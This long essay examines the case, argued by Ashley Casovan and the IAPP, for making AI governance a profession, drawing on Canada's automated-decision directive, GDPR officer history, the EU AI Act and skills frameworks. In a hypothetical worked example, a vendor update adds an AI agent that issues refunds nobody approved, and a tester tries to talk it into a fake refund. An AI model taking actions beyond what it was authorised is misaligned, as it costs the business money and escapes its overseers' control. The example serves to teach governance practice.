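# Ashley Casovan's case for making AI governance a profession

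## Who is Ashley Casovan, and what is the argument?

Ashley Casovan, a Canadian policy specialist, argues that organizations need people trained in AI governance, and that the work should become a profession. AI governance is the set of policies, roles, reviews and technical checks an organization uses to decide how AI may be built, bought and used. Examples include a hospital vetting a diagnostic tool before buying it and a bank testing its lending model for bias. The people who do this work were often hired for something else, such as law, privacy or security.

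Casovan works at the IAPP, a not-for-profit membership body founded in 2000 as the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The IAPP trains and certifies people who look after personal data for companies and governments, and since 2023 it has also offered training in AI governance. Casovan's goal, which the IAPP calls professionalization, is to make AI governance a recognized occupation with shared knowledge, credentials, norms and legal status.

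The association had settled on that goal before Casovan arrived. It opened an AI Governance Center in May 2023, and its chief executive, J. Trevor Hughes, told Tech Brew (2023) that month that the IAPP would professionalize the field "as quickly and as well as we possibly can". It is therefore useful to distinguish Casovan's claims from the association's.

### From Edmonton and Ottawa to the IAPP

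Casovan grew up in Alberta, where people can be wary of government intervention, as she told the IAPP for a 2023 profile. She worked on digital services for the city of Edmonton and then for the federal government. According to the Vector Institute's *Ashley Casovan*, she became Director of Data and Digital at the Treasury Board Secretariat, the department that sets management rules for other federal bodies. There she led work on the first version of a rulebook for government AI.

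That rulebook, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), took effect on 1 April 2019. It ties the safeguards on a system to the harm the system could do. Before a department puts an automated decision system into production, staff must complete the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system on one of four impact levels, which determines what the department must do next.

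An early draft checklist, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, set much stricter approval requirements for higher-level systems. A Level I system needed no special approval. Levels II and III went to a review board, and Level IV, for decisions with a very high impact on rights or interests, also needed specific authority from the Treasury Board. The law firm Osler lists other safeguards that depend on the level, including peer review by qualified experts, human involvement in the decision, extra training and contingency plans. The department must also publish its assessment and update it when the system changes.

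Casovan concluded from this work that oversight needs a human element, Swift (2024) reports in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*. Oversight depends on people who answer 106 questions honestly, reviewers who know enough to assess the answers, and an official willing to refuse approval, and the Directive can require such people but not supply them.

Casovan then ran the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that developed a certification for AI systems. On 12 October 2023 the IAPP announced her appointment as the first managing director of its AI Governance Center. She kept a seat on the institute's governing board (Responsible AI Institute, 2023). Casovan and Fennessy presented her new role in a live broadcast, *A conversation with IAPP AI Governance Center Managing Director Ashley Casovan*.

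### The case for a profession

The IAPP article *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* makes the case most fully. It describes the EU's AI Act as a draft and Canada's code of practice for generative AI as a proposal, so it probably dates from 2023. It is best read as the IAPP's position rather than Casovan's.

1. Rules need people to apply them. Without such people, in the IAPP's phrase, rules are "reduced to just words".
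2. Existing professions cover only part of the work. Staff in privacy, cybersecurity, data governance, risk, compliance and ethics can retrain quickly, and the IAPP wants them to, but it calls relying on them a partial solution because AI raises a broader set of risks.
3. Waiting for law leaves a shortage. The IAPP holds that organizations were still catching up long after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and it expects demand for hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals.
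4. Shared knowledge, credentials, legal recognition and ethical norms make practice consistent from one organization to the next. A profession that has them can also respond to new risks more nimbly than regulation and enforcement can alone.

From these premises the IAPP concludes that governments and employers should build the profession now, before the rules have settled.

The last premise contains most of the practical proposal. The IAPP uses "specialist knowledge" to mean a common body of practice that associations, governments and international bodies keep up to date. Credentials are certificates or licenses, ideally recognized across borders, that let employers check expertise. Legal recognition means that a law or official code directs organizations to put a qualified person in charge. The IAPP cites US Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to name officials responsible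 for AI. Its models for norms and ethics are the codes of conduct in law and medicine.

Casovan has made much the same case under her own name. On 7 December 2023, Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard testimony on a bill that included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Casovan told the committee that early investment in a professionalized workforce "pays dividends later" (*Evidence*, 2023), a line that also appears in the IAPP article. The foreword to *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (Jones, Casovan and colleagues, 2024) links to that article.

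In her testimony, Casovan also gave a reason that the article barely develops. She said that no single statute can foresee every use of a technology that changes this fast, but that technical standards can keep a law current and a trained person inside the organization can work out what compliance means in a particular setting. She therefore asked legislators to consider a designated AI officer, citing the privacy officers that British Columbia and Quebec already require and the chief AI officers that a US executive order had just created. The IAPP offered to draft the legal text, but Parliament never passed the bill.

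Elsewhere Casovan has stressed that the work needs many kinds of people. In the 2023 profile she called the IAPP's work for privacy professionals "an incredible formula" that could help many others who want to extend their AI skills. Shankar (2024), in *AI Governance Podcast*, lists connecting, educating and certifying practitioners among the topics of their conversation. According to the summary of The Road to Accountable AI's *Ashley Casovan* (2025), she explains that privacy and AI governance are converging and that practitioners must combine technical, policy and risk expertise. In December 2026 she responded to open letters from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, adding that the people who buy, use and govern AI systems shape AI's future as well as the developers in frontier labs.

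### How far the premises reach

That rules need people to apply them is hard to dispute, but the IAPP draws too strong a conclusion from it. A product manager with a short checklist and an afternoon's training also applies rules. Showing that the job calls for a specialist takes a further argument, and showing that the specialist should hold a certificate takes another. The IAPP nonetheless calls a robust community of qualified professionals "a necessary precondition for AI governance". Casovan's own Directive is a counterexample, since it took effect more than four years before the IAPP launched its first AI governance course. The weaker claim that the quality of the Directive's reviews depends on the people who carry them out still holds.

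Casovan's description of the work supports the claim about existing professions better than the IAPP's numbers do. In a 2026 interview, AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Casovan listed turning principles into concrete rules, setting up committees, following standards, testing systems for bias, finding security weaknesses and arranging independent audits. Few privacy lawyers trained for all of that. The same interview cites an IAPP finding that 67% of companies give their privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance, but that figure doesn't measure how well the function does the work. Casovan also conceded that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

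Breadth can also count against the case for a profession, because the work may not fit in one occupation if it runs from contract law to model testing. Casovan accepts in *AI Governance Skills Framework* that it spreads across many roles and job functions. Bianca Wylie, who works on public-interest digital governance, testified at the same hearing as Casovan. Wylie said that AI starts to make sense in a specific setting such as a factory or a dentist's office, so legislators should talk to people who work there and not to "general specialists". Wylie was not replying to the case for a profession, but the remark is a fair challenge to it. For example, a radiologist who learns some governance may be more useful to a hospital than a governance specialist with some knowledge of radiology.

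Casovan compared the predicted shortage mainly to the one in cybersecurity. She cited a 2022 study by ISC2, which counted 4.7 million cybersecurity workers worldwide and estimated that employers needed 3.4 million more. She offered this as an example of what happens when professionalization gets too little priority. But ISC2 itself has been certifying security staff since the 1990s, and that did not close the gap. The example shows that demand for workers can exceed supply in a technical field, but not whether starting certification earlier would have helped.

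Her survey evidence is more direct, though modest. In a 2023 IAPP survey on obstacles to running AI governance programs, 33% of respondents cited a lack of professional training and certification, and 31% cited a lack of qualified people.

Consistency and adaptability conflict more than the IAPP acknowledges. A syllabus makes practice uniform by fixing what people learn, but someone must keep rewriting it as the technology changes. The comparison with law and medicine is also generous to AI governance. A doctor who breaks the profession's code can lose the right to practice, whereas AI governance staff need no license and can keep working without a certificate, so their professional norms depend on the employer's willingness to respect them.

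### Certifying systems and certifying people

When Casovan moved from the Responsible AI Institute to the IAPP, she also moved to a different kind of certification. The Institute's certification examined an AI system in a particular use. According to a 2022 announcement by the Institute, its staff identify the harms a use could cause, adapt a general assessment to those harms and the relevant laws, and turn the result into a guide for auditors. An accredited outside auditor then examines the system and reports the result to the client.

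The institute's partnerships director, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, compared this to green-building labels, which apply to a building, not the real estate company. She told the Cybersecurity Law Report in 2023 that each certification involved 89 to 100 questions, each scored from 0 to 5. In the pilot, the accounting firm Ernst & Young assessed automated lending at ATB Financial, a commercial bank, and Canada's national standards body oversaw the exercise.

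The IAPP certifies people as Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals (AIGP). Swift reports that about 200 people took the first three-hour exam in Washington in April 2024.

The two certificates address different concerns. A loan applicant who learns that a lending system passed an audit knows that an outsider checked that system, for that use, against stated criteria, at a certain time. The applicant learns nothing about the bank's other systems, and the finding can be out of date after the next release. As an example of how quickly that happens, Casovan told AdExchanger that a routine software update can leave a company with an AI chatbot it did not have the day before.

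Certifying people is attractive because their knowledge carries over to systems that no auditor has yet seen, so a trained employee may notice the chatbot. But passing an exam is evidence only of what someone knew that day. It does not assure the loan applicant about any system, or show whether the employer gives that person the time, the access to engineers or the authority to stop a launch. The organization under scrutiny also pays the employee. Outside auditors are more independent, although they also need to keep their clients.

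Neither certificate makes the other unnecessary, and Casovan has not abandoned the earlier one. Her December 2026 column lists independent audits and evaluations among the tasks that need people. Auditors need training too, so the need to examine systems is part of the case for certifying people.

### The IAPP's commercial interest

The IAPP sells the training, exams and conferences that a new profession would need. Casovan openly told the Canadian committee that the association is neutral on policy except for its advocacy of professionalization. The one policy it campaigns for would therefore bring it customers, and a great many of them if a law required every company that uses AI to appoint a qualified officer.

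The IAPP sometimes presents evidence that AI governance professionals are needed while promoting its own training. Its *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) announced the launch of the association's AIGP course. In the same release, Hughes cited IAPP research finding that 60% of organizations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, while only 20% had a designated professional, and he called for closing this "workforce gap". But an organization can run a governance function without giving anyone that title, so the difference does not measure a shortage of qualified people. The organizations that promised to train their staff included Credo AI and Enzai, which sell AI governance products, and several law and consulting firms that could expect work from demand for AI governance.

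The IAPP's financial interest doesn't refute the argument. Medical schools profit from the belief that doctors need training, which is still correct. The IAPP is also a not-for-profit with long experience of the nearest comparable field, so it knows the subject. Its interest matters most where it is the main source of evidence, especially in its surveys of how many professionals employers lack. The interest also matters when weighing options that would earn the IAPP less, such as adding a few duties to existing jobs or spending the money on outside audits. Casovan admits that the survey sample leans toward privacy staff and that the work does not belong to any one role. These admissions deserve some extra weight because they make the IAPP's product harder to sell.

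## What does the privacy profession's history show?

The IAPP expects a surge in demand for AI governance staff because it saw one in privacy. In its case for a profession, the IAPP writes that privacy was already a growing field ten years earlier, but that the association was unprepared for the "exponential growth in demand" once regulators began requiring organizations to designate a qualified person. That history bears on whether a law can create such jobs and whether the people who fill them change what companies do, but the IAPP's evidence is mostly about the first question.

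### How the GDPR created demand

The duty to appoint a data protection officer comes from Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR. It binds organizations that decide how to use personal data and also the contractors that process data for them. Three kinds of organization must appoint an officer:

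- public authorities, except courts acting as courts;
- organizations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, such as an online advertising network;
- organizations whose core activities involve large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions.

The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but needs no certificate or license. The job is to advise the organization and its staff on their duties, monitor whether they comply, advise on impact assessments (written reviews of whom a use of data could harm) and deal with the regulator.

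Article 38 gives the officer unusual protection for an employee. The employer must involve the officer early in every data protection issue and provide the necessary resources and access. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management and may hold another job in the organization if the two don't conflict. The officer can warn the board and talk to the regulator, but nothing in the three articles lets the officer veto a project, so the decision remains with the organization.

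According to the IAPP's *Study*, no European law outside Germany had imposed such a staffing duty before. The *Study* estimated that Europe would need at least 28,000 officers, and the association later raised its forecast to 75,000 worldwide. In May 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, the IAPP (2019) estimated that 500,000 European organizations had registered a data protection officer.

That last figure counts organizations, not new jobs. One officer can serve a whole corporate group or several public bodies, and an outside contractor can do the work. Nine in ten IAPP members surveyed before the deadline said they would reassign an existing employee, according to Dark Reading's *75,000 Data Protection Officers Needed By 2018 To Handle EU Law*. The IAPP cautioned that its members' employers probably had more mature privacy departments than most.

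Still, much of the growth was real. In a governance survey with the accounting firm EY, the IAPP (2018) found that organizations had enlarged their privacy teams and spent an average of $1.3 million on the GDPR, and expected to spend another $1.8 million. The IAPP's *Only nine percent of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR* reports that nearly three in four organizations subject to the law had appointed an officer, whether or not the law required them to. The requirement therefore also influenced many employers it did not apply to.

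The IAPP advises building the AI profession before the rules settle. Privacy professionals had had an association since 2000, but their profession boomed when a law required employers to appoint someone. The IAPP plausibly concludes that earlier training would have eased the shortage, but that doesn't show that training people early will create jobs for them if no such law arrives.

### Does AI law create the same demand?

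The EU's AI Act, the closest counterpart to the GDPR, does not require anyone to appoint an AI officer. Its two main provisions on staff concern AI literacy and human oversight.

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, applies to developers (which the Act calls "providers") and deployers (organizations that use AI systems in their own work). From February 2025, it required them to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened that duty. Organizations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation's preamble says that a stringent duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller ones. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's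 *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

Even the stricter original version of Article 4 did not require a specialist. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on that version, told employers that they needed no certificates, AI officer or governance board to comply. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes the same view of the amended text in its *AI literacy*. It does advise organizations to document their training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. That risk gives organizations a reason to buy a course, but hardly to hire an AI governance professional.

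Article 26, on human oversight, requires more of those who deploy high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, under which deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

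The person with this authority need not resemble a data protection officer. The Act expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own staff, so a bank could assign oversight to the lending manager who already reviews the system's recommendations. Article 26 does not forbid the employer to instruct or penalize the overseer, and it does not give the overseer a direct line to top management. The article could lead many existing employees to take some training without creating a new occupation.

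The Act also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The Act does not specify who should write the assessments.

Most of this demand also lies in the future. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the 2027 deadline are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore use an older lending model for years before the Act required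 it to have a trained overseer.

The delay came partly from a shortage of technical standards, which are meant to explain how developers can comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Casovan told Canadian legislators that standards and trained people could together keep a law current. With Europe's standards late, organizations there have little fixed material to train people on.

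The AI Act creates governance tasks but does not require employers to appoint an officer to do them, and the IAPP credits that kind of requirement for the privacy profession's rapid growth. Employers may create AI governance posts anyway, as many appointed data protection officers without being obliged to. But those employers were copying a role that the law had defined, with a title, a list of tasks and a place in the hierarchy. Casovan's proposal for a designated AI officer in Canada would have supplied such a model. The EU, by contrast, has softened its AI literacy duty.

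### What carries over from privacy work

Many of the people taking on AI governance work come from privacy, and the two fields share a good deal of routine work. In April 2025 Casovan discussed this convergence with Kevin Werbach, a business school professor who hosts The Road to Accountable AI. They also discussed the hidden effects of automated decisions and efforts to define the skills that AI roles need.

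Casovan told AdExchanger that an organization first needs to know where it is using AI. Privacy staff can start that inventory from the records they already keep of what personal data the organization handles and why, which can help them find the departments that use AI. Staff who vet data processors can also ask how a vendor trained and tested its model, and whether it will give notice of updates.

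The impact assessments used in privacy and AI governance overlap, and the amended AI Act allows a deployer to copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights assessment. The IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024), a chart of the two fields with a table of resources, treats data governance, individual rights, enforcement and managing a system's life cycle as common to both.

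The chart also shows a conflict between data minimization and data democratization. A privacy officer normally tries to collect as little personal data as possible and restrict who sees it, whereas people building AI often want to collect more data and share it more widely. To test a lending model for ethnic bias, for example, a bank may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which a privacy officer would usually rather it did not hold. The amended AI Act allows the use of such data for bias testing only where it is strictly necessary and other data will not do, and requires safeguards such as access controls and deletion. A privacy specialist is well placed to design those safeguards, but choosing the statistical test and deciding how large a difference between groups is acceptable take other expertise.

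Some AI risks barely involve personal data. A model that controls pumps in a water plant can fail without processing anyone's details, and a coding assistant can introduce a security flaw into software that holds no customer records. An inventory organized around personal data could miss both. Even a complete inventory would not show how a model behaves under unusual conditions, so someone has to test it.

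Technical testing is also where privacy teams are weakest. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information systems, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026*. Technical expertise was the most common skills gap, named by 54%, and 47% said their technical privacy teams were understaffed. Only 13% used AI in their privacy function.

Privacy staff nonetheless seem to be getting much of the work. The IAPP found that 67% of companies put the privacy function in charge, which is probably an overestimate. Casovan concedes that the survey leans toward privacy staff, and a company with an active privacy office is more likely to employ someone who answers an IAPP survey. In the same research, 48% said they lacked the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals. Casovan also told AdExchanger that there is no consistent model yet, and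 that companies are drawing in cybersecurity and data governance staff too.

AdExchanger does not name the report behind the 67%. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) is a likely source. It draws on a 74-question survey of IAPP members, which ran from April to June 2025 and received more than 600 responses from 45 countries. But the report's public summary does not give the figure, and the IAPP runs other surveys, so the match is uncertain. Whichever survey it came from, the percentage describes organizations that IAPP respondents work for, not companies in general.

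### Did privacy professionals change what companies did?

The most encouraging research is *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. They interviewed corporate privacy officers regarded as leaders, as well as regulators and other specialists, in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the most ambitious practices in the United States and Germany, although the two countries' privacy laws have little in common. Leading companies in both gave privacy officers senior positions, involved them in product design and spread responsibility for privacy through the business. In France and Spain, the work more often consisted of meeting formal legal requirements.

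Bamberger and Mulligan credited outside pressure for much of the American results. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without first defining them all, and state laws forced companies to disclose data breaches. Executives needed someone who could anticipate what would anger customers or regulators. Professional networks, including the IAPP, helped privacy officers learn from one another. This supports Casovan's analogy well, though the evidence comes largely from accomplished officers describing their own field.

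Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, studied employees further down the hierarchy. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), he interviewed scores of people in the technology industry, including engineers and privacy staff, observed work inside companies and read internal documents. Many of the privacy professionals sincerely believed they were protecting users, but their employers steered them toward notices, consent screens and completed forms, which left data collection largely intact. Engineers often understood privacy narrowly, as security or as telling users what the company was doing, and privacy staff had limited influence on design.

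Waldman explains this with a theory that Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, developed by studying American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organizations, Edelman traced how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and antidiscrimination rules. Edelman and colleagues later analyzed federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted structures like these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

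*Working Law* (2016) brings this research together. Edelman argues that human resources staff and lawyers help to define what compliance means, and that courts then adopt their definition. The danger is symbolic compliance, in which an organization adopts visible signs of compliance, such as policies and officers, without the conduct the law was meant to produce. Edelman did not claim that every compliance office is ineffective. Some do change how an employer behaves, but an office's existence alone is poor evidence that it has done so.

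The dispute is partly about the effects of vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan saw vagueness as useful because an executive who could not predict the regulator's next case had to listen to the privacy officer. Edelman argues that it lets the company's own professionals settle for whatever the company finds convenient. Both can be right, because a company stays alert to a vague rule if a capable regulator may reject its interpretation, and otherwise can interpret the rule as it likes.

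The choice of interviewees also explains some of the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leading privacy officers, so their research is better evidence of what the role can achieve than of what it usually achieves. Waldman studied an industry in which many companies earn money from personal data, where one would expect privacy staff to struggle. Neither project measured how much employing a privacy officer reduced the data a company collected, or how many people it protected from harm.

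The IAPP's surveys give a rough sense of how far appointments ran ahead of compliance. In the release that reported officers at nearly three in four organizations, only 9% of privacy professionals said their organization complied fully with the GDPR. One in five respondents to the 2018 survey expected never to comply. In *Measuring Privacy Operations 2018*, an IAPP survey of nearly 500 participants, most of those subject to the GDPR had completed fewer than five of the law's impact assessments since it took effect. These figures come from the law's early days, full compliance is a demanding standard, and an organization with little high-risk processing needs few assessments. Still, the figures support the 2019 statement by Hughes, the IAPP's chief executive, that "just appointing a DPO isn't enough".

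The privacy precedent is therefore stronger evidence that companies would hire AI governance professionals than that those professionals would change how companies behave. A specific legal duty can get people appointed quickly. Whether those people change anything seems to depend on whether they reach the people who design products, and on whether someone outside the company can penalize it for ignoring them.

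### How durable are privacy teams?

Privacy jobs have proved less secure than the IAPP's account of steady growth suggests. In ISACA's 2026 survey, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of respondents expected their privacy budget to shrink in the next 12 months, and only 22% expected it to grow. ISACA surveys individual practitioners, so a change in who answered may explain part of the drop in team size, but probably not all of it, given the budget forecasts.

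The legal duty that set off the hiring did not prevent this. The GDPR protects the data protection officer from dismissal for doing the job and requires the employer to provide enough resources, but it sets no minimum team size, so a company can keep its officer and cut the analysts and engineers who do most of the checking. ISACA found that 56% of respondents thought their board gave privacy adequate priority, so even a sympathetic board may not protect the budget. If AI governance goes to the privacy office by default, it may go to a smaller team that already lacks technical staff.

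## What would an AI governance professional do, and what must they know?

Whether a privacy team can absorb AI governance depends on what the work involves. Casovan's most detailed description of the work is the AI Governance Skills Framework, which the IAPP published on 30 September 2026. It classifies jobs by their main tasks and the skills and knowledge those tasks require, so that a hospital and a bank advertising for an AI risk manager can mean roughly the same job.

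### The Skills Framework

Casovan's reason for the framework is that product, legal, engineering and policy teams all do some AI governance, and if nobody has settled who does what, they repeat one another's work or work toward different goals. The IAPP also wants to use the framework to work out what training people need.

The IAPP first used its own surveys from 2023 to 2026 to see what AI governance work employers were assigning and whether it came on top of an existing job. Between January and July 2026, it collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance, from several regions and industries. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance (checking whether a system meets stated criteria). It then described the jobs using a template that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had designed for cybersecurity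 roles.

The framework has two parts. "Executive Functions" identifies the leaders who are accountable for AI governance, and "Professional Profiles" describes the roles that support it day to day. The division makes sense for a large organization, because the executive accountable for an AI system probably hasn't tested it personally.

Job profiles are good evidence of what employers ask for, but employers may ask for the wrong things. The method also misses people who do the work under another name, such as a lending manager who oversees a credit model but has no mention of AI governance in their job description. Casovan doesn't present the classification as final. She writes that the rules of the field are "still in flux", and that the market must mature before the IAPP can map the profiles to a standard such as the EU's general framework for digital skills. The IAPP labels its own framework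 a member resource, which fits poorly with the aim of giving the whole field a common vocabulary.

### How technical must the job be?

The tasks Casovan listed for AdExchanger fall into four groups: policy, compliance with standards, technical evaluation, and ethics and assurance. Her example of a standard was the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. She said people still need a strong understanding of regulation, but employers now also expect them to understand different ways to evaluate an AI system technically. In assurance, accountants and internal auditors already know how to check evidence, but some must now learn enough about AI to review it.

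SFIA, a general skills framework for digital work, is more specific about how much technical knowledge is enough. Under the framework, governance staff should understand how an AI system is built and where an organization can place controls on it. They should know how models behave, where the data came from and what "drift" is (a change in a model's performance after launch). They should be able to read logs and model documentation, but they need not build the system themselves. Auditors need deeper knowledge because they must trace data and models from end to end and question the evidence that others give them. Engineers need to know the relevant regulations and when to escalate a problem.

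Troester-Falk writes in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that privacy staff studying for the AIGP certificate may recognize much of the work, including risk assessment, analysis of data use, vendor oversight and transparency. That makes the certificate a convenient way for them to enter the field. But a three-hour exam is better at testing knowledge, such as what drift is, than practical skills, such as finding drift in a log.

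The knowledge the job requires is also becoming more detailed. In her December 2026 column, Casovan contrasted that year's IAPP congress in Brussels with the previous year's high-level talks on the AI Act. One session covered what an assessor would ask to see under EN 18286, a new European standard for quality management that someone studying for the exam in 2024 would not have learned about.

Employers seem to value the certificate, but less than experience. Heather Domin, who runs responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech and holds the AIGP, says in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) that the certificate stands out when recruiting. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) reports that such certificates are gaining popularity, but that direct AI experience is "the overwhelming priority for hiring companies". Barclay Simpson's ranking is probably the better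 guide, because the IAPP sells the certificate and a recruiter has less reason to favor one qualification over another.

### One profession or many jobs?

SFIA also offers an alternative to building a new profession. It holds that AI governance is a set of responsibilities spread over many jobs, and it groups them into four "archetypes":

- engineering and operations staff, who build and run AI systems responsibly;
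- governance and assurance staff, who set requirements and judge whether systems meet them;
- change staff, who work out how AI affects people's jobs and train them for it;
- independent auditors, who check whether the governance itself works.

Each responsibility can sit at one of seven levels of seniority. In SFIA's example, a Level 4 engineer sets up monitoring for a model, and a Level 5 governance lead makes sure such monitoring is mandatory. A Level 6 executive starts a company-wide AI risk policy, and a Level 7 board member decides how much AI risk the organization will accept. SFIA applies its existing definition of governance as a skill to AI, and it advises organizations to add the responsibilities to existing roles where they can rather than create new ones.

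Casovan, who calls AI governance a team sport, would accept much of this. The disagreement is over whether the team needs members whose main job is AI governance, with their own training and credentials, or whether lawyers, engineers and auditors can each learn the part that concerns them.

According to the 2025 report, large companies can divide the tasks among several roles, while smaller ones look for one person who can cover them all. Small companies therefore have the best reason to hire a generalist of the kind the AIGP certifies, but they also have the most trouble meeting SFIA's firmest condition, that separation between the archetypes is "not optional". A generalist who writes the policy, assesses a system against it and then reports that the policy works is checking their own work. A company with one such employee would need an outsider to report on whether the policy works.

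Employers also face competing vocabularies, and none will be useful as a shared language until people settle on one. Besides the IAPP's profiles, there is a European set, CWA 18398:2026. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* matches the European profiles to SFIA's own skills, but SFIA warns that its levels are not directly equivalent to those of the EU's general framework.

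### A worked example

The case below builds on Casovan's example of an update that unexpectedly adds an "agentic" chatbot, which can take actions as well as write replies. The case follows the steps she recommended to AdExchanger. The retailer and what happens to it are hypothetical, but the practices of named companies come from the 2025 report.

An online furniture retailer uses a vendor's software to sort customers' emails. An update adds an AI agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

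**Discovery.** A customer service team leader sees refunds that no colleague approved and calls the AI governance manager, who adds the agent to the company's inventory of AI systems. IT switches off the refund function until someone has reviewed it. The retailer was lucky that anyone noticed. Boston Consulting Group catalogs its internal and client projects in a risk management tool and starts assessing risks before a project begins, but a vendor's update may never become a project. Executives at TELUS, a Canadian communications company, appoint "data stewards" throughout the business and give them special training. That might help here, because someone in the affected department should know what to look for.

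**Ownership.** Houlihan argues in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* that every use of AI should have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence supporting its approval. The owner here is the head of customer service, who runs the service and can turn the agent off. The governance manager organizes the review.

**Harm assessment.** Casovan wants organizations to ask how each use affects people, not just which risk category it falls into. The governance manager therefore meets with customer service staff and the privacy officer to list what could go wrong. The agent could refuse a valid refund, invent a returns deadline or give one customer another's address. A refund agent might fall into a low-risk legal category, but a customer waiting for a $900 refund on a broken sofa may need the money for rent.

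**Testing.** An engineer runs the agent on 1,000 past refund requests with known correct outcomes. The agent wrongly refuses 3% of valid requests overall, but 9% of those from customers who write in poor English. A security tester then tries to talk it into refunding an order that never existed. At TELUS, any employee can join the "Purple Team", which tests AI systems for weaknesses before release. Customer service staff would be useful members because they know how people complain.

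**Safeguards.** The engineer caps the refunds the agent can approve, sends every refusal to a human, and limits the agent to the orders of the customer it is talking to. The training manager shows staff how to overrule the agent. The engineer can measure the gap between fluent and less fluent writers, but the head of customer service, advised by the governance manager, must decide whether any remaining gap is acceptable.

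**Legal duties.** A lawyer checks whether the retailer must tell customers they are dealing with AI, and how customers can challenge a refusal. The privacy officer finds out what personal data the vendor now receives and updates the data protection assessment. The head of customer service approves the agent, and the governance manager records the decision and the evidence for it. Mastercard would send a potentially high-risk system to a council of senior leaders, which its chief privacy officer and its chief AI and data officer co-chair.

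After the IAPP's Global Summit in April 2026, Casovan described a panel on the events that governance teams increasingly need to track, including new data sources, reports of harm, changes in a system's functions or performance, and new laws. For the retailer, a rise in complaints about refunds or another vendor update would reopen the review. An internal auditor who had no part in the approval later checks whether people read the refusals or clicked through without reading them.

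Most of the expertise in this case belongs to people other than the governance manager. The engineer found the language gap, the lawyer knew the duties and customer service knew the customers, which supports SFIA's account. But before the governance manager stepped in, it was nobody's job to treat the update as more than a software change or to bring those people together. This is the best argument for having at least one person whose main job is AI governance, although a capable operations manager with some training might be able to do the work in a company with few AI systems. The argument also assumes that others will wait for the review, which depends on how much power the role has.

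### How many people do this work?

The 2025 report gives some idea of how organizations staff the work. In spring 2024 the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, asking 25 questions about AI governance. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, including Casovan, combined the results with case studies of seven companies. The IAPP published the report jointly with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

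Of the organizations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance, as were 30% of those not yet using AI. Only 8% of all organizations, and 10% of those working on AI governance, were recruiting an AI governance professional. Yet just 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more AI governance staff over the next 12 months.

These figures are compatible because many employers give the work to existing staff. On average, respondents expected to need to "task" 9.8 people with AI governance over the next year. A few large employers probably raise that average, since 78% of respondents gave a figure between 1 and 10. Most respondents (64%) also called their AI governance budget insufficient. A majority called it sufficient only among organizations spending more than $5 million.

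The answers about obstacles give weaker support to the IAPP's case for credentials. Respondents most often named poor understanding of AI and poor understanding of compliance duties, at 49% each. Fewer, 31%, named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, the same share as in the IAPP's 2023 survey. Only 13% named a lack of professional training or certification, down from 33%. The question's wording may have differed between the surveys, and the IAPP launched its AIGP course between them. If the figures are comparable, training became easier to find while qualified people stayed just as scarce. About half of respondents may want the colleagues who build and use AI to understand it better, which a certificate for specialists would not achieve.

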